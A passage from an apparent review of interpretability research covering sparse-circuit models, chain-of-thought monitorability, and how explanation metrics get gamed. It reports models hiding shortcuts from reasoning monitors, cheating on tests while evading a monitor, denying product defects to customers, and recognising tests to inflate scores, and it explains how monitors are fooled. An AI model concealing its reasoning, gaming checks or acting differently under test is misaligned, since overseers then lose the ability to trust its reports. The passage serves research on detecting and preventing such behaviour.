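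The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A circuit for closing lists gives the best evidence of transparency, because it led to predictions about new inputs. The model has to write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. The circuit implies that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting brackets exactly. In simplified numbers, one open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates flat from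 nested lists. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat that nested list as flat.

The model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also predicted that stray open brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. A description such as "counts the nesting depth" would have fitted the ordinary examples just as well but predicted neither failure.

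### The cost, and what small circuits leave open

For a given size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect such models will probably never match the most capable ones.

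They therefore tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on where Python code needs a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two models share some concepts, but not yet that they use them in the same way.

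The detailed explanations cover just three tasks, which Gao and colleagues chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including the time spent removing leftover parts by hand. Even then, the circuits were not cleanly separate from the rest of the network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the list circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the explanation leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

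This is a serious limitation for safety, because pruning starts from a behaviour that someone has already named and can produce examples of, so it can't discover a hidden objective. A model could also have simple circuits for brackets and quotation marks but a complicated one for deception. In these models, concepts were more often spread over several neurons when the task was more complex. Some features, such as the bracket average, carried information in their strength as well as in whether they were on. Describing such a feature as present or absent loses that information, much as a reader of a concept bottleneck misses the difference between 0.98 and 0.94.

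Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They describe circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability". Circuit size also depends on the researchers' choices. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats the level of sparsity as one such choice and compares models of about 416 million parameters at five levels, from fully dense to 90% zeros.

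### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a random nonzero weight instead of a chosen task. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most in a large sample of text. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the places where the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

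To test a function, they remove the weight and then restore it only where the function applies. The recovery score is the share of the damage that this repairs. They then do the reverse and restore the weight everywhere else, which gives the inverse score. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the function applies brings the loss down to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The final score is

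$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

which is 0.8 in this example. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. This last condition excludes functions that apply nearly everywhere.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. To pass the strictest test, a function needed a reliably high average score on ten more samples of text.

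| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

(The abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

The dense models are needed as controls because, with 100 attempts per weight, some function will often fit the original text by chance. In Pythia, 12% of weights passed that way, but almost none passed the strictest test. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one had 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one on the original text and more than six times as many on the ten new samples, so testing on the original text alone greatly understated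 the difference.

Part of the gap may reflect how much each weight affects the loss. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one changes the loss very little and that weight's score is noisy. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models still scored better when they compared weights with effects of similar size. But the dense models had few or no weights with large effects, so the comparison is weakest in the range where sparse models did best.

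Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no explanation that passed the strictest test. Counting zeros as understood would hide this, because the Python model is about 99% zeros and would score at least 99% even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave the zeros out of their percentages. Their functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even a complete set would not explain how the model reaches an answer.

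### Penalising what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of bad behaviour. But models trained to write nothing the monitor would flag can learn to keep the bad behaviour and make it harder to see, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

Google ran into this problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details are in the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the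 solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half. Suppose the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the start and 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in suspicious words would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than from mentioning far fewer of them.

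In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since models can also get better at finding shortcuts through ordinary training. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

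Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that any penalty from an imperfect monitor creates this incentive. If a violation earns an extra reward $g$ and the monitor detects it with probability $d$ and then subtracts $p$, the violation pays whenever

$$g > d\,p$$

If a violation has a gain of 1, a penalty of 3 and a detection rate of 50%, the expected penalty is 1.5, which outweighs the gain. If the model can lower the detection rate to 25%, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 and the violation becomes worthwhile again. Training can therefore favour either good behaviour or concealment, depending on which is easier to learn. Baum accepts that better monitors help, but doesn't think they remove the incentive.

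### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning for being informative instead. Their method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. Reasoning $z_i$ then earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

where $o_i$ is the output that followed it and $|o_i|$ is that output's length in tokens. The model gives this output the probability $p_i$ after its own reasoning, and $\bar p_i$ is the average of its probabilities after all $n$ pieces of reasoning, including its own. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning for the same prompt.

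For example, a model might make four attempts at a question with a one-token answer. If the first answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other attempts, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), about 0.98. If all four pieces of reasoning are vague and give the answer the same probability, the reward is 0. The average reward over many attempts estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does. Anwar and colleagues also cap the reward for the most informative reasoning, so that training concentrates on the least informative.

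On its own, this reward would permit a private code like the one in which "Rome" means Paris. The model could learn to write "I'll sort the list" whenever it was about to copy the expected test results into its program. The reasoning would then mislead a reader even though it predicted the output perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's outputs can drift from the original model's when both are given the same prompt and reasoning. This lets the model change the reasoning it writes, but discourages it from changing which output follows from a given piece of reasoning.

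In the hardest test, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning, then compared several versions of their method. A program counted as a cheat if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Training | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheats detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
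| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Informative reward, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The same monitor detected far more cheats after the model was trained with the full method, and the control for length shows that longer reasoning accounts for little of this increase. Without the constraint, the monitor detected an even larger share of cheats but raised many more false alarms. Based on these averages, about 78% of its alarms were right with the full method, compared with about 25% without the constraint. The model trained without the constraint also wrote less than half as many correct programs.

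Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Much of the benefit came from a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues combined reasoning from one version of the model with outputs from another, and found that the new model wrote more correct programs mainly because its reasoning would also have led the old model to write correct code.

The method worked better on a model that had learned to hide product defects from customers. After training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%. The constraint may have been unnecessary or even harmful here, since the model stopped lying altogether without it. The gains were smaller for a model that had learned to shorten its reasoning. On a set of science questions, training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as judged by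 a language model, while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor also improved. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor read partial reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. A simple probe on the model's activations improved from 71% to 80%, although the reasoning became shorter.

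The model could earn the reward just by stating its answer early in the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues removed these early answers and found that monitorability hardly changed. They also looked for signs of faithfulness. In the programming and customer-support tests, cutting the reasoning short affected the output more after training, and the output agreed more often with what the reasoning described. On the harmful requests, the reasoning became more consistent with the answers but had no more influence on them than before.

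### Comparing the two approaches

Google's run penalised what the model wrote about a shortcut, so the model could reduce the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. Under the informative reward, the model gains nothing by leaving it out if the reader then can't tell which output will follow, which is a good reason to expect less concealment. But a model that openly plans to cheat and then does so can earn as much of the informative reward as one that doesn't cheat. Developers still need another way to discourage cheating, and they could combine this reward with a monitor's penalty, as earlier work by Anwar and others did.

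The results are hard to compare because Google's run and the experiments by Anwar and colleagues used different models, tasks and measures. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring.

Another limit of the formula is that it rewards reasoning only for revealing differences between attempts. If a model cheats on every attempt at a task, cheating is equally likely after any of its reasoning, so admitting to it adds nothing to the reward. The programming model initially cheated 86% of the time, which left some honest attempts for comparison. If a hidden objective influenced every answer in the same way, there would be no such contrast, and this training would not reward the model for disclosing it.

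## Can optimisation close the gap?

Anwar and colleagues trained models to write more informative reasoning, whereas a penalty Google applied by accident taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning. Both sides of the dispute over optimising for interpretability therefore have evidence to cite. Optimists think researchers can refine a score until the easiest way to raise it is to make the model or explanation more transparent. Sceptics think a capable optimiser will always find an easier way to raise the score.

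### Using the best-scoring explanation

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) argue that if a metric defines what a good explanation is, then the highest-scoring explanation is the best one, and researchers should search for it directly. If they would hesitate to use that explanation, they don't think the metric defines quality.

Optimising for a metric does not always produce a good explanation. One metric checks whether a classifier's answer changes when someone deletes the word that the explanation ranks as most important. Trying each word in turn finds the explanation that scores best. But in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", deleting any one word is unlikely to change the answer, so every word counts as unimportant under this metric.

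Zhou and Shah chose two more widely used metrics for their main experiment. Suppose a classifier has confidence $f(x)$ in its answer for a text $x$ of $L$ words, and an explanation ranks the words by importance. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence falls as the top-ranked words disappear, and sufficiency measures how much is missing when only the top-ranked words are present:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }l})\big], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\text{only top }l})\big]$$

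A good explanation has a high $\kappa$ and a low $\sigma$, so the optimisation maximised $\kappa-\sigma$. For example, suppose the text is "truly great film", and the model's confidence is 0.9 when "great" is present and 0.5 otherwise. Ranking "great" first gives $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, so $\kappa-\sigma = 0.2$. Ranking it last gives $\kappa-\sigma = -0.2$.

The average sentence in their data had 19 words, which allow about 10¹⁷ rankings, far too many to test. They used beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time. At each step, it extends every partial ranking with each remaining word and keeps only the 100 best results.

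On a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the search scored 0.720, while random rankings scored 0.006. The best existing method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered versions of the text, scored 0.649. A search that kept only one partial ranking at a time still scored 0.697 and ran more than ten times faster than LIME.

Zhou and Shah then looked for signs that the search had exploited the metric. They tested its explanations on four other metrics, where they scored best on one and competitively on two. Random rankings scored best on the fourth, which Zhou and Shah traced to a flaw in that metric. When they added noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed ahead.

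They also planted words and sentences in reviews and trained models that had to rely on them. The search and LIME both found short planted words perfectly. When only positive reviews contained planted sentences, the search placed 92% of the planted words among its top-ranked words, and LIME placed 84%. When both classes contained them, LIME did better, with 72% to the search's 67%. The explanation that maximised the metric was therefore usually good but not always the most accurate.

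This is evidence for the optimists, although it comes from one classifier and one dataset. The search was also very limited, because it could only put a review's words in order and couldn't change the classifier or write misleading text.

### Raising the same scores by changing the model

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised these two scores without improving the explanations at all. They relied on the fact that a review with words missing doesn't look like an ordinary review. A small detector sorted the inputs into three kinds, and their program treated each kind differently:

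- For a whole review, it passed on the original model's answer.
- For the highlighted words alone, it reported complete confidence in that answer.
- For a review without its highlighted words, it reported no confidence in it.

Suppose the original model is 70% confident in "positive" for the whole review and 40% without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. The altered model's confidence is still 70% for the whole review but 0% without those words, so the score rises to 0.7.

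The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews. (Hsia and colleagues highlighted a fixed 10% of the words instead of averaging over every number of words, so the values aren't comparable with those from the beam search.)

| How the highlights were chosen | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The altered model was exactly as accurate as the original on whole reviews and usually gave the same explanations. Yet its random highlights scored higher than LIME's did on the original model. These metrics were fairly reliable when the optimiser could change only the explanation, but failed completely when it could change the model.

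### Goodhart's law with numbers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a simple case in which a score is the sum of a goal and an error. With transparency as the goal,

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the score, $G$ is transparency and $\xi$ is the error. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected transparency of a candidate with score $m$ is

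$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

About one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more. A candidate that scores exactly 4 has an expected transparency of 2, so its transparency is probably lower than its score but much higher than average. Each further point of score adds half a point of expected transparency, so selecting for higher scores keeps helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this shrinkage, known as regressional Goodhart, as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

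Choosing from more candidates can lower transparency if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that raises its average error from 0 to 10. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected transparency of about 1.6, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 has about 1.1, because a group that large almost certainly contains flawed candidates and one of them will score highest.

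El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more general version of this. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls towards zero extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation can become negative, and further selection does harm. They suggest, as a rough guide for such errors, that even a score with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

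All of this assumes that the optimiser only chooses among candidates. Suppose instead that each unit of effort can add either 0.2 to transparency or 1 to the error. Ten units can then raise the score by 2 through transparency or by 10 through error. An optimiser that maximises only the score will put all its effort into increasing the error, and transparency won't improve.

Picking among finished explanations of a fixed model is closest to the first calculation, if nobody wrote them to score well. The beam search falls between the two, since it builds explanations to score well but can't change the model. Training an explainer gives the optimiser more control over the error, because the explainer can learn whatever wording raises the score. For example, a natural language autoencoder reconstructed activations well from mostly implausible statements.

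Training the model itself gives the most control. The model produces the behaviour that the score measures, so it can learn to behave differently on test inputs, as Hsia and colleagues' altered model did. Training may not find such a trick, but the score alone doesn't penalise it.

### Repairing scores

Optimists reply that a flawed score should be fixed. If each repair removes an easy way to raise the score without improving transparency, and real improvements are rewarded as much as before, optimisation should gradually make models more transparent. Some repairs clearly work. For example, Chen stopped the marked tokens from giving away the answers in fuzzing tests.

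*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds such protection into its score from the start. The score is the correlation between whether inserted text influenced the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions that text. A model that always mentions the text, or never does, scores zero. Optimisation could still produce less obvious tricks, according to the paper.

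*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a fix for the weakness that Hsia and colleagues exploited. Under its definition, an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. This training makes the model's reaction to missing words less likely to result from the text being unfamiliar. But a model could still learn to detect the changed inputs and process them differently if training rewards this.

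Such repairs can fail, and an earlier metric called EVAL-X is an example. Its developers wanted to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative", so they scored explanations with a separate evaluator trained on text with random words missing. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the answer that still got the best possible scores.

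They leave open the possibility of finding better metrics, and compare the search to the development of differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that researchers reached after years of other proposals. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because differential privacy comes with proofs that cover every possible attack of a certain kind, and no comparable guarantee exists for explanations of large networks.

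Repairs also depend on someone noticing the failure. Singh and colleagues could see the answers to their tests in the text the evolved models printed. A false account of a model's motives might be harder to spot.

### Hidden and varied tests

The optimists' argument doesn't require perfect tests. In the example with ten units of effort, suppose researchers add hidden tests that catch most tricks, so that a unit of effort spent on the error now raises the score by only 0.1 on average. A unit spent on transparency still raises it by 0.2, so optimising the score should now favour transparency.

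In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to write reasoning that scored higher on one measure of faithfulness, then tested whether their scores on other measures improved. Three of the measures involve damaging the reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with meaningless symbols, and the score rises if the model loses confidence in its answer. A fourth involves rewording part of the reasoning, and the score rises if the model keeps its answer.

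Training on one of these four measures raised another in 96 of 144 cases. Random changes would have raised it in about 72, so the measures seem to share something. But training on the inserted-mistakes measure lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases.

The conflict was clearer when the researchers merged pairs of trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All six merged models beat the original on all three damage tests, sometimes scoring more than three times as high, but all six did worse on the rewording test. The merged models may have become more sensitive to any change in their reasoning, including changes that shouldn't matter. Someone using only the damage tests would have concluded that faithfulness had improved greatly.

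Another kind of measure checks whether a model's answer changes after the model is made to forget the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning. Training on this measure gave more consistent results, raising the other scores in 47 of 55 cases. This supports the optimists' view that some scores are better targets than others, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for faithfulness to check any of them against.

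Tests stay hidden only if the optimiser can't query them. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied AI agents that design prediction models and give reasons for their choices. A verifier tests each reason by undoing the choice it explains. If an agent says that income matters, the verifier removes income, retrains the model and records how much accuracy falls. The basic score is the average fall, so an agent can raise it by leaving out weaker reasons. Suppose two of eight reasons each account for a fall of 0.04 and the other six for none. The average is 0.01, but it rises to 0.04 if the agent leaves out those six.

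The agents didn't discover this trick, even when the verifier's score dominated their objective. Lee, Kim and Park don't take this as proof that the score is robust, because the agents made at most 38 proposals and the feedback they received didn't include the number of claims. When told to make fewer claims, the agents made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks.

Other agents could query the verifier before submitting their reasons. On data about credit applicants, the share of claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the score on unseen data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The scoring rules, rather than gaming, may explain the fall. They capped each measured drop at 0.02 for small models, and only the agents with access to the verifier submitted models that small. Those agents could hardly have reached 0.034, however faithful their reasons were. The experiment shows a plausible way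 for hidden tests to leak, but it provides only weak evidence that the leak does damage.

### Readability without a loss of accuracy

If readable models always performed worse, developers would have a reason to avoid them. Optimists argue that training can often produce many models with similar accuracy, so a search may find one that is easier to read and performs just as well. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, accuracy rose in every case on a dataset of science questions. On a harder dataset of logic questions, it rose in 17 of 30 cases, and the average hardly changed.

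In their search, Singh and colleagues also found more accurate models with readable displays, but many of the displays left out part of the predictor. Making a language model readable can take an enormous amount of computing power, as it did for the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues built. Readable models exist in some cases, but this doesn't show that one exists for every capability developers want. Optimists can answer that a safety case may need only part of a model to be readable, if researchers can show that the rest doesn't matter for the claim.

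### Automated interpretability research

AI agents can try far more ideas than human researchers can. One way to direct them would be to have one agent invent interpretability methods and a second agent use them on tasks the first has never seen. The inventor's reward would be the average improvement,

$$R = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(q_t^{\text{with method}} - q_t^{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of hidden tasks and $q_t$ is the second agent's result on task $t$ with a fixed amount of computing power. A suitable task might be to predict which of 1,000 prompts will get the best performance from a model. Brute force can check the answer, but a good understanding of the model should make it much cheaper to find. This reward doesn't require anyone to define transparency in advance.

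*Pando* gives some idea of what agents can achieve. The researchers planted simple rules in 720 copies of a small language model, such as answering "yes" only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. An AI predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. For models that had learned no explanation of their rule, it was right 75.0% of the time without tools and 79.7% with RelP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

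Claude Code then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictor. On the scenario it had worked on, its best version was 82.7% accurate, compared with 80.7% for RelP. On two other scenarios, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.6%. These gains are within the margin of error, but the predictor improved more clearly at identifying which parts of the input mattered. The agent refined and combined existing methods but found no new kind of signal.

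Both sides can cite this result. The gains carried over to new scenarios, so the agent doesn't seem to have been exploiting its test. More capable agents might find further improvements. But even with planted rules and exact answers, a long search made only modest progress.

The agents' work is harder to judge when a task has no exact answer. Suppose a language model acts as the judge, and its scores for the same explanation vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. An agent that submits one explanation 100 times can expect its best score to be about 0.125 too high. Researchers can prevent this by scoring the final submission again on new tests. The volume of results is harder to handle. If agents produce hundreds in a day, people need some way to tell which ones deserve attention, and another score would have the same weaknesses.

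This matters most for questions about a model's long-term aims. Nobody can check by brute force whether a model is secretly working towards a distant goal, so it is unclear what a reward for finding such goals would measure. Methods that agents develop on checkable tasks might still help, but only if the same internal structures matter in both cases.

### Missing targets and shared blind spots

Sceptics argue that repairing a score works only if researchers can tell whether a change has brought it closer to measuring transparency, and that they usually can't tell this for a naturally trained model. Zhou and Shah show that evaluation can become circular, because any method for producing explanations can also serve as a metric. It scores other explanations by their similarity to its own, so it always ranks first. A high score therefore means little unless researchers can justify the metric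 on other grounds.

Zhou and Shah suggest two kinds of independent evidence. In tests with planted answers, the evaluator knows something that the explainer doesn't, so the explainer can't simply search for the highest score. Researchers can also measure whether an explanation helps people with a practical task. Both provide a target for optimisation, but only for behaviours that researchers can plant or tasks they can set.

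In their paper on interpretation as evaluation, Lee and colleagues instead think that explanations that stay the same across different methods and under small changes are generally faithful. The themes such explanations share could then help researchers refine a poorly defined goal. This is a good way to find hypotheses, but several methods can agree because they all make the same mistake.

Optimising against several tests is especially dangerous when the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose researchers have 1,000 false explanations and five tests that each catch 80% of them. If the tests fail independently, a false explanation will pass all five with probability 0.2⁵, so probably none of the 1,000 will survive. But if every test misses the same 50, those 50 will survive. If an optimiser keeps whatever passes, the false explanations it keeps will be almost entirely those 50, and adding more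 tests of the same kind won't help.

The best response is to use tests that fail for different reasons, such as interventions on activations, planted answers and predictions by people who have never seen the score. Researchers can estimate how much the tests' failures overlap by running all the tests on explanations known to be false, but only for the kinds of falsehood they have thought of.

### Stronger optimisers and recognisable tests

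Future models may be able to game a test that today's models cannot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when models optimise an imperfect reward, and warned that its results might not hold once models could actively manipulate that reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that cheating has since become more sophisticated as models have become more capable, although the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but models often look for another way to cheat when researchers block the first.

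Better AI also helps the people who design tests. One model can search for flaws in a score before another trains on it, and researchers can write new tests after training has finished. This may let testers keep up with the optimiser, but they have to find nearly every serious flaw because the optimiser can exploit a single one they miss.

If a model recognises tests, as Hsia and colleagues' altered model did in a very simple way, adding more recognisable tests will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Researchers could draw tests from real use instead, but this is difficult for rare and dangerous situations. Internal signs of test recognition help only if researchers have identified them correctly.

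### When each side would be right

The optimists are most likely to be right when the model stays fixed, the explanation makes claims that people can check, and the optimiser never sees the final tests. Large errors must also be rare, or researchers must stop searching before those errors dominate. Under those conditions, raising the score should usually raise transparency too, even if by less.

The sceptics are most likely to be right when training changes the model, when the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, or when nobody knows how to check the claim. All three conditions can apply to a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

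To find out which description fits a particular method, researchers can optimise it at several strengths, freeze the results, and ask people who had no part in the work to write new tests with known answers. Suppose the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8. If accuracy on the new tests rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, optimisation is still producing transparency of the kind those tests measure. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and then falls to 45%, the last round has only raised the score, and the researchers should return to the version before it. A stronger optimiser or a different kind of model would need new tests, because the score and accuracy might stop rising together at a different point.
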